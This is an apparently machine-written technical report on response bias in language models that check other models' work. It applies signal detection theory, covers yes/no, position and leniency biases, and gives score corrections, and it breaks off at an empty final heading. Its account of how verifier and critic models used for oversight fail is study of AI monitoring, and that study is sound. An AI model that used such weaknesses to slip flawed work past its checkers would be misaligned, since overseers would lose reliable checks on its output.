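# Response biases of language models that check other models' claims

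## What response bias is and how it is measured in a verifier

Language models now check a good deal of what other language models write. A verifier is a model that reads another model's claim, program or summary and accepts or rejects it. A verifier's mistakes are often mostly of one kind. For example, one verifier may accept nearly everything, while another flags a lot of sound work. Psychologists call a tendency towards one answer, regardless of whether it is right, a response bias. This report also discusses judges, which score work, pick the better of two candidates or rule on debates, and critics, which look for faults in another model's work and report them to a judge or a person.

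The harm a response bias does depends on how the verdict is used. Often the verdict filters output. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, list code review, content moderation and compliance checks among the settings where one model audits another, because generative systems produce work faster than people can read it. A filter that is too strict sends good work back to the people whose workload it should reduce. In other cases the verdict scores a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, and the share of answers the judge marks correct becomes the published result. The verdict can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model towards whatever the verifier passes.

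Verifiers also matter to scalable oversight, the study of methods meant to let weaker supervisors check stronger AI systems, often with AI help. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the problem as one of supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, also give an older definition, which is about making limited human attention go further. Volume is already a problem, since by the companies' own figures AI writes 75% or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many proposals therefore give the human supervisor an AI critic, and there is early evidence that this helps. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people who had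 model-written critiques found more flaws in answers and took hardly any longer. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) argues that giving a critique is often easier than judging a complete answer. But critics also invent problems, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes, and a critic that objects to everything is as unhelpful as one that never objects. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

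### Four outcomes, two kinds of mistake

A claim is right or wrong, and the verifier accepts or rejects it, so a check can come out in four ways.

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | error caught | false acceptance |
| Claim is right | false rejection | good work passed |

This report uses "false acceptance" for passing a claim or piece of work that is wrong, and "false rejection" for flagging one that is right, because papers differ on which class they call positive. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the positive response, so their "false alarm" is a right answer that the verifier rejected. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false positive is the opposite mistake, a wrong answer that the judge passed. In machine learning, "sensitivity" usually means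 the share of positive cases that a classifier finds, but it has a different meaning in the theory below. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, point out that a verifier that is "conservative" in the technical sense is slow to assert an error and therefore lenient towards the work.

Neither error rate is very informative without the other. If a developer changes a prompt and the verifier's false rejections drop by half, the verifier may have become better at recognising correct work, or it may have become reluctant to flag anything. Mazaheri and Mazaheri make this point about their own measurements, and so test every condition on 929 correct and 929 faulty mathematical solutions.

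### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory turns the two rates into two more informative numbers. Psychologists have long used it to study how people judge whether a faint tone or flash occurred. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, write that it applies to any area of psychology where people have to tell two types of stimuli apart. Right and wrong claims are close enough to two types of stimuli for the theory to apply to verifiers.

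We can model a verifier as assigning each claim an amount of evidence that the claim is wrong. Wrong claims get more on average, but the amounts for correct and wrong claims overlap, because a subtle error can look less suspicious than a correct argument in clumsy prose. On a plot, the amounts form two bell curves, with correct claims on the left and wrong claims on the right. The verifier sets a threshold and rejects every claim above it.

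The sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. It measures how well the verifier tells wrong work from right work, wherever it draws the line. The threshold, c, is the position of that line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the verifier needs a lot of evidence before it rejects, and a negative c means that it rejects readily.

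Nobody observes the curves themselves, but the two rates are enough to recover both numbers. Let H be the share of wrong claims that the verifier rejects and F the share of right claims that it rejects. (F is the false rejection rate, and the false acceptance rate is 1 − H.) Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(97.7%) is 2 and z(2.3%) is −2. z(H) is how far the line lies to the left of the peak for wrong claims, and z(F) is the same distance for right claims. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) therefore gives the gap between the peaks, wherever the line is. Their average is how far the line lies to the left of the midpoint between the peaks.

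*The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives a small set of example counts. Applied to a verifier, they describe one that rejects 20 of 25 wrong claims and 10 of 25 right claims. Its hit rate H is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate F is 0.4, so z(H) is 0.842, z(F) is −0.253, and d' is 1.095. The threshold is about −0.29, which indicates a mild bias toward rejecting claims.

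### Why accuracy hides the bias

Two verifiers with d' = 2 are equally good at telling right claims from wrong ones, but they can differ in bias. A lenient one with c = +1 would reject 50% of wrong claims and 2.3% of right ones, while a strict one with c = −1 would reject 97.7% of wrong claims and 50% of right ones.

Suppose each verifier checks 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. The lenient verifier catches 50 of the wrong claims and passes about 880 of the 900 right ones, so about 930 of its verdicts are correct. The strict verifier catches about 98 of the wrong claims but passes only 450 of the right ones, so about 548 of its verdicts are correct. If 900 of the claims are wrong instead, the strict verifier gives about 930 correct verdicts and the lenient one about 548.

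| | Lenient (c = +1) | Strict (c = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims rejected (H) | 50% | 97.7% |
| Right claims rejected (F) | 2.3% | 50% |
| Accuracy, 10% of claims wrong | 93% | 55% |
| Accuracy, 50% of claims wrong | 74% | 74% |
| Accuracy, 90% of claims wrong | 55% | 93% |

Neither verifier changed between the rows. Only the error rate of the material did, that is, the share of the checked claims that are in fact wrong. Anyone who tested on mostly sound material would call the lenient verifier excellent and the strict one barely better than a coin toss, and would reach the reverse verdict on mostly faulty material. (For comparison, a program that accepts everything without reading it scores 90% when a tenth of the claims are wrong.)

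Accuracy also doesn't account for how serious each kind of mistake is. In the batch with 10% errors, about one in nineteen of the claims that the lenient verifier passes is wrong, compared with about one in two hundred for the strict verifier. But the strict verifier also sends back 450 good claims. Which verifier is the better filter depends on the claims, since passing a wrong drug dose can do more harm than passing a wrong restaurant tip.

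A threshold away from zero isn't necessarily a fault. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold for a verifier with d' = 2 is about +1.1 when 10% of the claims are wrong and −1.1 when 90% are. The threshold becomes a problem when it stays fixed while the proportion of wrong claims changes, or when it moves for reasons unrelated to the claims being checked. In one experiment by Chen and colleagues, pooled accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 entirely because the threshold shifted, while d' did not fall. Low sensitivity calls for a more capable model, whereas a badly placed threshold calls for recalibration.

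The same thing happens with real judges. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two candidate judges for detecting safety violations in 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which were violations. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the clean responses. Judge B caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. B has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, and the higher F1, a popular summary score that depends on both the mix of the test set and which class is called positive. By the formulas above, A is slightly more sensitive (d' of about 1.7 against 1.6), and B differs mainly in having a higher threshold.

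Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, the average of the share of wrong items rejected and the share of right items accepted. It does not depend on the error rate of the material, and A scores higher on it, 0.81 to 0.75. But it does not show the direction of a bias. The lenient and strict verifiers in the worked example both score 74%. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, report a similar pair of real models from a test of whether a model knows when to call a software tool. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, reached balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, yet gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed.

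It is safest to publish the rates of both false acceptances and false rejections, which can only be measured on items whose true status is known. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, checked 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Only 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong, but nearly all of those were false acceptances. It credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and denied them only 0.1% of the points they contained. A standard reliability coefficient that needs no labels did not reveal this leniency, since it was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for perfect ones.

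### What a biased verdict does to scores and training

A model's reported score on a benchmark is the share of all its answers that the judge accepts, whether right or wrong, so a judge that accepts everything gives every model 100%. Lee and colleagues use a judge with a false acceptance rate of 30% and a false rejection rate of 10%. This judge gives a score of 60% to a model that is right half the time and 84% to a model that is right 90% of the time. It overstates the accuracy of models that are right less than 75% of the time and understates the accuracy of models that are right more often than that.

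If both error rates are known, the score can be corrected by subtracting the false acceptance rate and dividing the result by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A score of 84% then becomes (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 90%. The error rates must be estimated from human labels. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, about 200 labelled examples are needed to narrow the uncertainty interval to less than ten points.

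Using the same judge for every model makes comparisons safe only if the judge's error rates are also the same for every model. In that case, the measured gap between two models is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through an example where the rates differ slightly. A new version of a system is truly two percentage points better than the old one, but the judge accepts its right answers three percentage points less often, so the new version appears a quarter of a point worse. More test questions would not help, because they reduce random error but not the judge's bias. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore asks evaluators to justify any use of one set of error rates for several models.

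Training is less sensitive to some verifier errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short Python programs and deliberately corrupted its rewards. The model wrote a group of programs for each problem, and with a set probability the researchers inverted every test result in the group. At rates up to 20%, the trained model scored within about one percentage point of a model trained on clean rewards, although the uncertainty intervals allow for a larger loss. This noise flips passes and failures at the same rate, so on average it weakens the training signal without changing which programs it favors.

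A language model's errors in checking a program may depend on what the program looks like. When the experimenters replaced the real tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass, the best validation score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and to 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the two verifiers differed in both how often they erred and the kinds of errors they made, so the share of the loss that comes from response bias is unknown.

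### Where the two numbers need care

The formulas for d' and c assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption for three small models on factual questions and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. That study used the probability each model gave to its own answer, not verdicts on another model's work. When the widths are unequal, moving only the threshold also changes d' slightly, so a small change in d' is weak evidence of a change in sensitivity. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% are also a problem because they make z infinite. Researchers use a standard correction to move such rates slightly inwards, so a d' computed near the ceiling depends partly on that correction.

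Comparing c across benchmarks is also risky. Dong and colleagues explain that a c calculated from labelled examples is relative to those examples. A verifier with a fixed threshold will look stricter on a set of blatant errors than on a set of subtle ones, because the midpoint between the curves has shifted. Comparing c across conditions is fine when the items are the same.

A model's threshold for answering "Yes" may reflect how much evidence it requires, a preference for the word "No", or both. Dong and colleagues separated the two by reversing the question. For instance, they asked whether using a tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant the tool should be used. In four of the 16 models tested this way, a preference for "No" accounted for most of the apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after the word preference was removed.

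### Swapping the order

A judge that compares two texts does not answer yes or no, so its response bias takes another form. The most obvious is position bias, in which the verdict depends on where a text appears in the prompt. Researchers detect it with an order-swap test, in which they show the judge the same two texts in both orders. If the same text wins both times, position did not decide the verdict, but if whichever text is shown first wins both times, it did.

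Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, using pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30.0%. Claude-v1 was consistent on only 23.8% and favoured the first answer on 75.0%. Part of this bias was a preference for the label "Assistant A", since Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the experimenters renamed the assistants. The test was hard because the answers were sometimes so alike that people could not have ranked them, which left the judge to decide on something other than quality.

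As a remedy, the same paper proposes counting a win only if a text wins in both orders and calling everything else a tie. This keeps position from affecting the tally, but a badly biased judge will then return mostly ties. The order-swap test needs no labels, so it cannot show whether the consistent verdicts are right. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer text will get a perfect score.

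Zheng and colleagues also compiled the early list of judge biases: position bias, verbosity bias or length bias (a preference for longer text), and self-enhancement bias or self-preference (a preference for the judge's own text). They had too little data to determine whether self-enhancement bias existed. Later work, reviewed in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), added harder benchmarks with pairs of answers that differ in correctness. It found that judges whose judgments stay the same after irrelevant edits can still fail to respond to edits that should change them.

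## Do models tend to say yes? Tests with reworded questions

Acquiescence is the tendency to answer yes, or to agree, whatever the question. Survey researchers have documented it in people for decades, and one common estimate of the effect is around 10%. People may answer "Is the weather good?" differently from "Is the weather good or bad?", so guides to survey design advise against yes/no and agree/disagree questions. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) cites a study in which Honduran households were 13% more likely to say yes to a yes/no question than to give the equivalent answer on a scale.

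In experiments with reworded questions, most models lean towards one answer, but which answer depends on the model and the wording, so the results don't show a simple tendency to say yes. Models could well have picked up that tendency from the human text they learn from, and "Is this solution correct?" has the same form as the survey questions that people tend to answer with yes. A verifier with this tendency would accept too many incorrect solutions.

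### Agreeing and saying yes

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, gave 176 opinion questions to nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation. One version of each question offered two options, such as whether the United States was more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The other version suggested the first option, often with "Wouldn't you agree that", and asked for yes or no. Six models chose the suggested option more often in the second version, by 2 to 19 percentage points. One chose it less often, and two showed no significant change. However, some models' answers shifted just as much when the researchers scrambled letters in the original question, which hardly affects people's answers. One kind of scrambling moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers by 29 points, while the leading question moved them by 6.

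Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, because a "yes" to it does not always signal agreement. Braun ran a much larger test on five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o. The material was 7,595 questions about legal texts, from seven English tasks, one German and one Polish. Some tasks were legal, such as spotting a non-compete clause, and others were linguistic, such as recognising a definition. Each question came in five wordings, which makes 37,975 variations:

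- a neutral choice between two labels (is this clause "Valid" or "Void"?)
- a plain yes/no question (is this clause valid?)
- "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

Comparing a model's answers to the third and fifth wordings shows whether it tends to agree with the statement or favours the word "yes". A model that tends to agree will answer "yes" to the third and "no" to the fifth, while a model that favours the word "yes" will answer "yes" to both.

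In English, the plain yes/no question produced between 31% and 203% more answers meaning the second label than the neutral question did. The "do you agree" form had a similar effect. Braun also reports more "no" answers to the "do you disagree" form in four of the five models, and concludes that models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. With the German "do you agree" form, for example, "no" answers rose by 268% for Mistral and fell by 57% for Gemma. Each of these languages had only one task, so the differences from English could come from the language or the task.

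The conclusion about "do you disagree" rests on a doubtful comparison. Braun compares "no" answers to that form with choices of the second label in the neutral form. But someone who answers "no" when asked whether they disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, which is the first label. In all five models, "no" answers were less common than choices of the first label in the neutral form. The table gives the English results as shares of all answers.

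| Model | First label, neutral question | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "No" to "do you disagree" | "Yes" across both forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% | 49% |

The first three columns record the same opinion of the text, so their values would match for a model unaffected by the wording. Such a model would also answer yes to exactly half of the agree and disagree questions combined. Four of the five models answered yes at least 60% of the time. Braun's counts suggest a bias towards "yes" on this pair of questions in four models and almost none in GPT-4o.

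Every model did, however, apply the first label less often when the question was reworded as a yes/no question. This may be partly because the neutral question always named that label first. When Llama-3.1-8B had to choose between "Cap" and "Uncapped" for 1,246 contract clauses, it answered "Cap" for all but five, although only half contained a cap on liability. The plain yes/no question raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%, so most of its new "no" answers were right.

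The wording of the question may also explain some of the earlier shift towards yes. In Braun's English data, all five models answered yes more often to "don't you agree" than to "do you agree", by four to eight percentage points.

### Judging statements against a text

The evidence that models lean towards "no" is stronger in tests that are closer to verification. Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, asked three models to mark statements as true or false according to a passage. They turned each of 2,290 yes/no questions into a pair of statements, one that the answer was yes and one that it was no. The two statements in a pair require the same knowledge, and exactly one is true. In one example, ChatGPT marked both statements false when the question was whether quartz would be useful to people if plants died off and there was no oxygen.

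All three models rejected true statements more often than they accepted false ones. The last two columns below show each model's sensitivity and threshold, calculated from its error rates.

| Model | True statements rejected | False statements accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% | 0.4 | −0.39 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% | 0.8 | −0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% | 1.6 | −0.14 |

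GPT-4 was more sensitive and less biased. The rates exclude "unknown" answers, which were common only for Mistral. Each model then rewrote the passage and the question in its own words before judging. This reduced ChatGPT's false rejections to 38%. It raised GPT-4's from 26% to 45% but lowered GPT-4's false acceptances from 18% to 10%. GPT-4's d' barely changed, so rewriting had mostly raised its threshold for accepting a claim. While rewriting, GPT-4 often wrote that the passage held no relevant information, which suggests that some of its "false" verdicts meant the passage didn't support the claim.

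*Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) found a similar lean after converting reasoning benchmarks into yes/no questions, a format that includes answer verification, according to the paper. In a follow-up, *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) tested whether models were rejecting the claims themselves or just favouring the word "no". They first probed each model's knowledge, then compared yes/no questions with a choice between two written-out statements, using four models and seven datasets. The lean towards the negative answer was stronger in the yes/no format, and strongest where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. In those cases, the yes/no format increased the lean in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, so models seem to default to "no" when they lack the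 knowledge to answer.

Supplying the relevant passage weakened this effect. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering usually strengthened it.

### Word, position and verdict

Lu and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the answer word by changing its meaning. They had five models classify 213 news headlines as positive or negative while role-playing survey respondents. When "yes" meant positive, the models called 23% of the headlines positive. When they were asked whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, they called 59% positive. With the neutral labels K and L, they called 25% positive, well below the 40% that the same models gave on a rating scale. Avoiding the word "no" therefore did not remove their lean toward calling headlines negative.

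People are also inconsistent when a question is reversed, but less so than language models. In an experiment by Cheung, Maier and Lieder that 404 Media reported, people's answers about everyday moral conflicts differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points depending on whether the question asked about taking an action or not taking it. The gap for four language models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

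Reversing the question is a limited test, because a model that answers "yes" may be biased toward the word itself, its position in the list of options, or the affirmative verdict. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, varied these separately in 1.35 million trials on moral dilemmas with ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed the action. The study also varied the order of "yes" and "no", and in another set of prompts it replaced the words with labels such as A and B.

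Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest apparent bias, −0.91 on a scale from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes"). The answer word accounted for −0.70 of this and its printed position for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6-Luna with reasoning off looked nearly unbiased (−0.08) when Huang reversed the question, which is the usual check. With neutral labels, however, it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the closest result to human acquiescence in any of these experiments. Reasoning changed the mix of biases without reliably removing them, although Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small ones. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the study cannot show how much such a bias would reduce a verifier's accuracy.

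### A benchmark where the direction depends on the model

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on 14,320 short prompts with an answer key. Probability operators are words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, if the premise is that someone is probably going to a party, the answer to whether they might be there is yes, and the answer to whether they are certain to be there is no. Other prompts contain a negated question, which reverses the expected answer.

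The researchers calculate each model's accuracy twice, once on questions where "yes" is correct and once on questions where "no" is correct. The model's bias is the first accuracy minus the second. Their main score, the competence floor, is the lower of the two accuracies. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0%, and one that guesses at random has a floor of about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy where "yes" is correct | Accuracy where "no" is correct | Mean | Floor |
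|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 95% | 22% | 58% | 22% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 29% | 89% | 59% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52% | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 64% | 69% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57% | 82% | 69% | 57% |

DeepSeek-R1 32B and Granite have higher means than Gemma 3 12B because their near-perfect accuracy on one kind of question makes up for very poor accuracy on the other. High accuracy on one kind can't make up for low accuracy on the other in the floor, but the floor doesn't show the direction of the bias, so it is best read alongside the two accuracies.

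Fifteen of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no", and only nine had a floor above 50%. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had one of the most extreme biases, at +0.82. The experimenters switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum wherever they could, so the results apply to immediate answers. In three of the four model families with several sizes, larger models tended to be less biased, but the bias never fell steadily with size.

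The answer key probably exaggerates the strongest models' lean towards "no". If we know only that someone might attend, we can't tell whether they probably will, yet the key counts "yes" as correct when the question is whether it is false that they probably will. Opus 4.7 matched the key on only 25% of the negated questions about invalid inferences, but on at least 76% in every other group. On the affirmative questions alone, it scored 89% where "yes" was correct and 87% where "no" was, so it showed almost no bias. DeepSeek-R1 14B scored about 90% and 13% on the same affirmative questions, so its bias towards "yes" does not depend on the disputed items.

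### Calibrating the answers

If a model leans towards one label, a developer can measure this bias and correct for it. Hasan and colleagues trace this method, label calibration, to work from 2021. The developer first gives the model a prompt with no real content in place of the claim and records the probability it assigns to each answer. Suppose it assigns 70% to "yes" and 30% to "no". For a real claim, the developer divides the model's probabilities by these baselines and rescales the results to add up to one. A "yes" of 65% then becomes about 44%, and the verdict changes to "no". Later versions estimate the baseline from words typical of the subject or from the average prediction over a batch of real questions.

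This kind of calibration moves the threshold without changing sensitivity. It might therefore help a model like Granite, if its probabilities still separate right claims from wrong ones, but it cannot help Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost no bias to remove and still performs near chance.

A single correction also works only if the lean is constant. The lean towards "no" that Song and colleagues measured was strongest where the model lacked knowledge, so a correction large enough for unfamiliar claims could make the model too lenient on familiar ones. In Hasan and colleagues' benchmark, the lean also varied with the type of question. 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" on the easiest inference, but they split roughly in half on the two hardest. The wording affects the lean too, so a baseline measured with one prompt may not suit another.

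### How to word a verification question

Small changes of wording can matter more than the choice of model. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with the logically equivalent "Is it not correct that…?" Accuracy across the models was 52% with the first wording and 34% with the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes 24% of the time with the first and 85% with the second. In everyday English the second wording often invites agreement, so the models may have been following ordinary usage. Either way, verification prompts should avoid the second wording.

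A question such as "Is the answer 42?" also contains a candidate answer. *FramingQA* (2026) found that models gave inconsistent answers about the same fact depending on whether the question named the correct option or a wrong one. A verifier has to see the claim it is checking, but the prompt can present the claim and then offer two full statements, such as "the solution is correct" and "the solution contains an error". Song and colleagues' results support using this format instead of a bare yes or no. Even relabelling the answers as "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" reduced the lean towards "no" in three of their four models. The order of the options should vary, because Huang found that their position affects the answer.

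An "I don't know" option usually reduces unfounded "no" answers, but it can also reduce correct ones. When Song and colleagues added one to the yes/no questions, Qwen2.5-7B withdrew 60% of its correct "no" answers on questions to which it had shown that it knew the answer. A verifier that did the same would leave undecided some wrong claims that it had caught without the option.

Huang instead drops the fixed answers. The model states its decision in its own words, and a second model records which option the first model chose, without judging the case again. Two model families agreed on 99.3% of these transcriptions and never recorded opposite decisions. The decisions also largely matched the views the models expressed on rating scales.

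## Accepting almost everything: fourteen models check feedback on student programs

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check one another's feedback on student programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. This bias towards accepting feedback was much more uniform than the bias in the tests with reworded questions, where some models leaned towards yes and others towards no.

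The study used 366 faulty Python programs from 69 high-school assignments. Each model received the assignment, the student's code and the test cases, and wrote a corrected program with comments on particular lines. In a typical case, a student has to swap the values of two variables but writes a line that assigns each variable to itself. A valid comment would explain how to write the swap. Each of the 14 models then checked the comments from every model, including its own, which required about 193,000 verdicts.

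Human experts labelled every comment from six of the models, 5,973 in all. They judged 453 (7.6%) invalid. Of these, 362 gave wrong advice and 91 referred to code that was not in the student's program. The experts counted redundant remarks and optional style tips as valid. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% for GPT-4 to 95.4% for Claude 3 Opus.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception among the verifiers. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments, the highest rate, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest. A verifier that accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones has a sensitivity (d') of 1.08 and a threshold for rejecting (c) of +1.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a sensitivity of 1.07 and a threshold of +0.45. So it was no better than a verifier at those bounds at telling valid comments from invalid ones, but it needed less evidence to reject a comment.

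The prompt may have encouraged acceptance, because it attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and the verdict in the printed worked example is "valid". But it also included a warning that the comments might be invalid and an instruction to analyze the student's mistakes before giving a verdict. Jain and colleagues don't compare this prompt with others, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

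### What this does to a quality score

Suppose a verifier at the bounds, accepting 96% of valid comments and rejecting 25% of invalid ones, checks 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid. It accepts 888 of the 925 valid comments and about 56 of the 75 invalid ones, or 944 in total. A developer who reports the accepted share as the generator's quality will publish 94.4%, although only 92.5% of the comments are valid. The verifier judges about 90.7% of the comments correctly, compared with 92.5% for accepting every comment unread.

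| Verifier | Valid accepted | Invalid rejected | Reported quality (true: 92.5%) | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 92.5% |
| At the bounds | 96% | 25% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.0% | 81.5% |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, accepting nearly everything is the best policy. With a d' of 1.08 and 7.5% of the comments invalid, the best threshold is about +2.3, and a verifier using it would catch fewer than 4% of the invalid comments. Leniency is a problem only for someone who wants to find the invalid comments or measure how many there are.

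A stricter verifier doesn't necessarily measure quality more accurately. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates would understate the quality of this batch by 11.5 points. In the experiment itself, scores were usually too high, but the largest error by any single verifier was an underestimate. That verifier scored Qwen Coder Plus at 75.2%, while the score from human labels was 92.8%.

Besides the overstatement of 1.9 points, the scores shrink the differences between generators. At the bounds, each point of true quality raises the score by only 0.21 points. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are 8.9 points apart by the human labels, would score 93.2% and 95.0%.

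Researchers still publish uncorrected scores of this kind. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026), GPT-4.1, one of the 14 verifiers above, judged 442 pieces of feedback. It labelled 92.5% helpful and 2.0% incorrect, and the researchers took this as support for using such feedback in classrooms. If GPT-4.1 caught a quarter of the incorrect feedback and never flagged correct feedback, the true share of incorrect feedback would be about 8%. The study doesn't report GPT-4.1's real error rates on this task, which may well be different.

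### Correcting the score

If we know a verifier's two rates, we can work back from the reported score to the true quality. Let g be the share of comments that are valid, a the share of valid comments that the verifier accepts, and r the share of invalid comments that it rejects. The verifier then accepts a share 1 − r of the invalid comments, so the share it accepts overall is:

P = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − r)

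Collecting the terms in g gives P = (1 − r) + g(a + r − 1), and therefore:

g = (P − (1 − r)) / (a + r − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues use the same formula in the correction described earlier. In the example, (0.94425 − 0.75) / 0.21 gives the true value, 0.925.

The denominator, a + r − 1, is how much more often the verifier accepts a valid comment than an invalid one. It is zero for a verifier that accepts everything, which makes correction impossible. At 0.21, an error of one point in P moves the estimate by almost five points (1 / 0.21 = 4.8). With 1,000 comments, chance alone gives P a standard error of about 0.7 points, which the correction increases to 3.5 points. Any verifier that rejects less than 25% of invalid comments has a denominator below 0.25, so the correction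 multiplies such errors at least fourfold.

Errors in the two rates also affect the estimate. If the developer believes a is 98% when it is really 96%, the estimate drops from 92.5% to 84.5%, while the same two-point error in r moves it by less than one point. Although the low rejection rate is the more striking defect, the correction depends much more on knowing a precisely because most comments are valid.

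The correction therefore needs many human labels. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating g to within two points either way would take about 10,000 labelled comments, even with the best split between valid and invalid ones. About 670 would be enough if people labelled a random sample of the generator's own comments instead, so the correction saves work only if the same labels can be used for 15 or more generators. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between chatbot answers, where human labels alone outperformed the corrected verdicts of all seven judges they tried. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the correction to outperform human labels alone.

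The formula works well with an accurate verifier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar ones and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones. These rates make the denominator 0.84, so an error in P grows by only about a fifth.

At the other extreme, in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of AI agents that handle transactions found only about a fifth of the known error patterns. In one batch it reported no errors. No correction can recover the true error rate from a result like that, and the paper concludes that the rate could be anything until people check some of the cases.

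### Majority vote and minority veto

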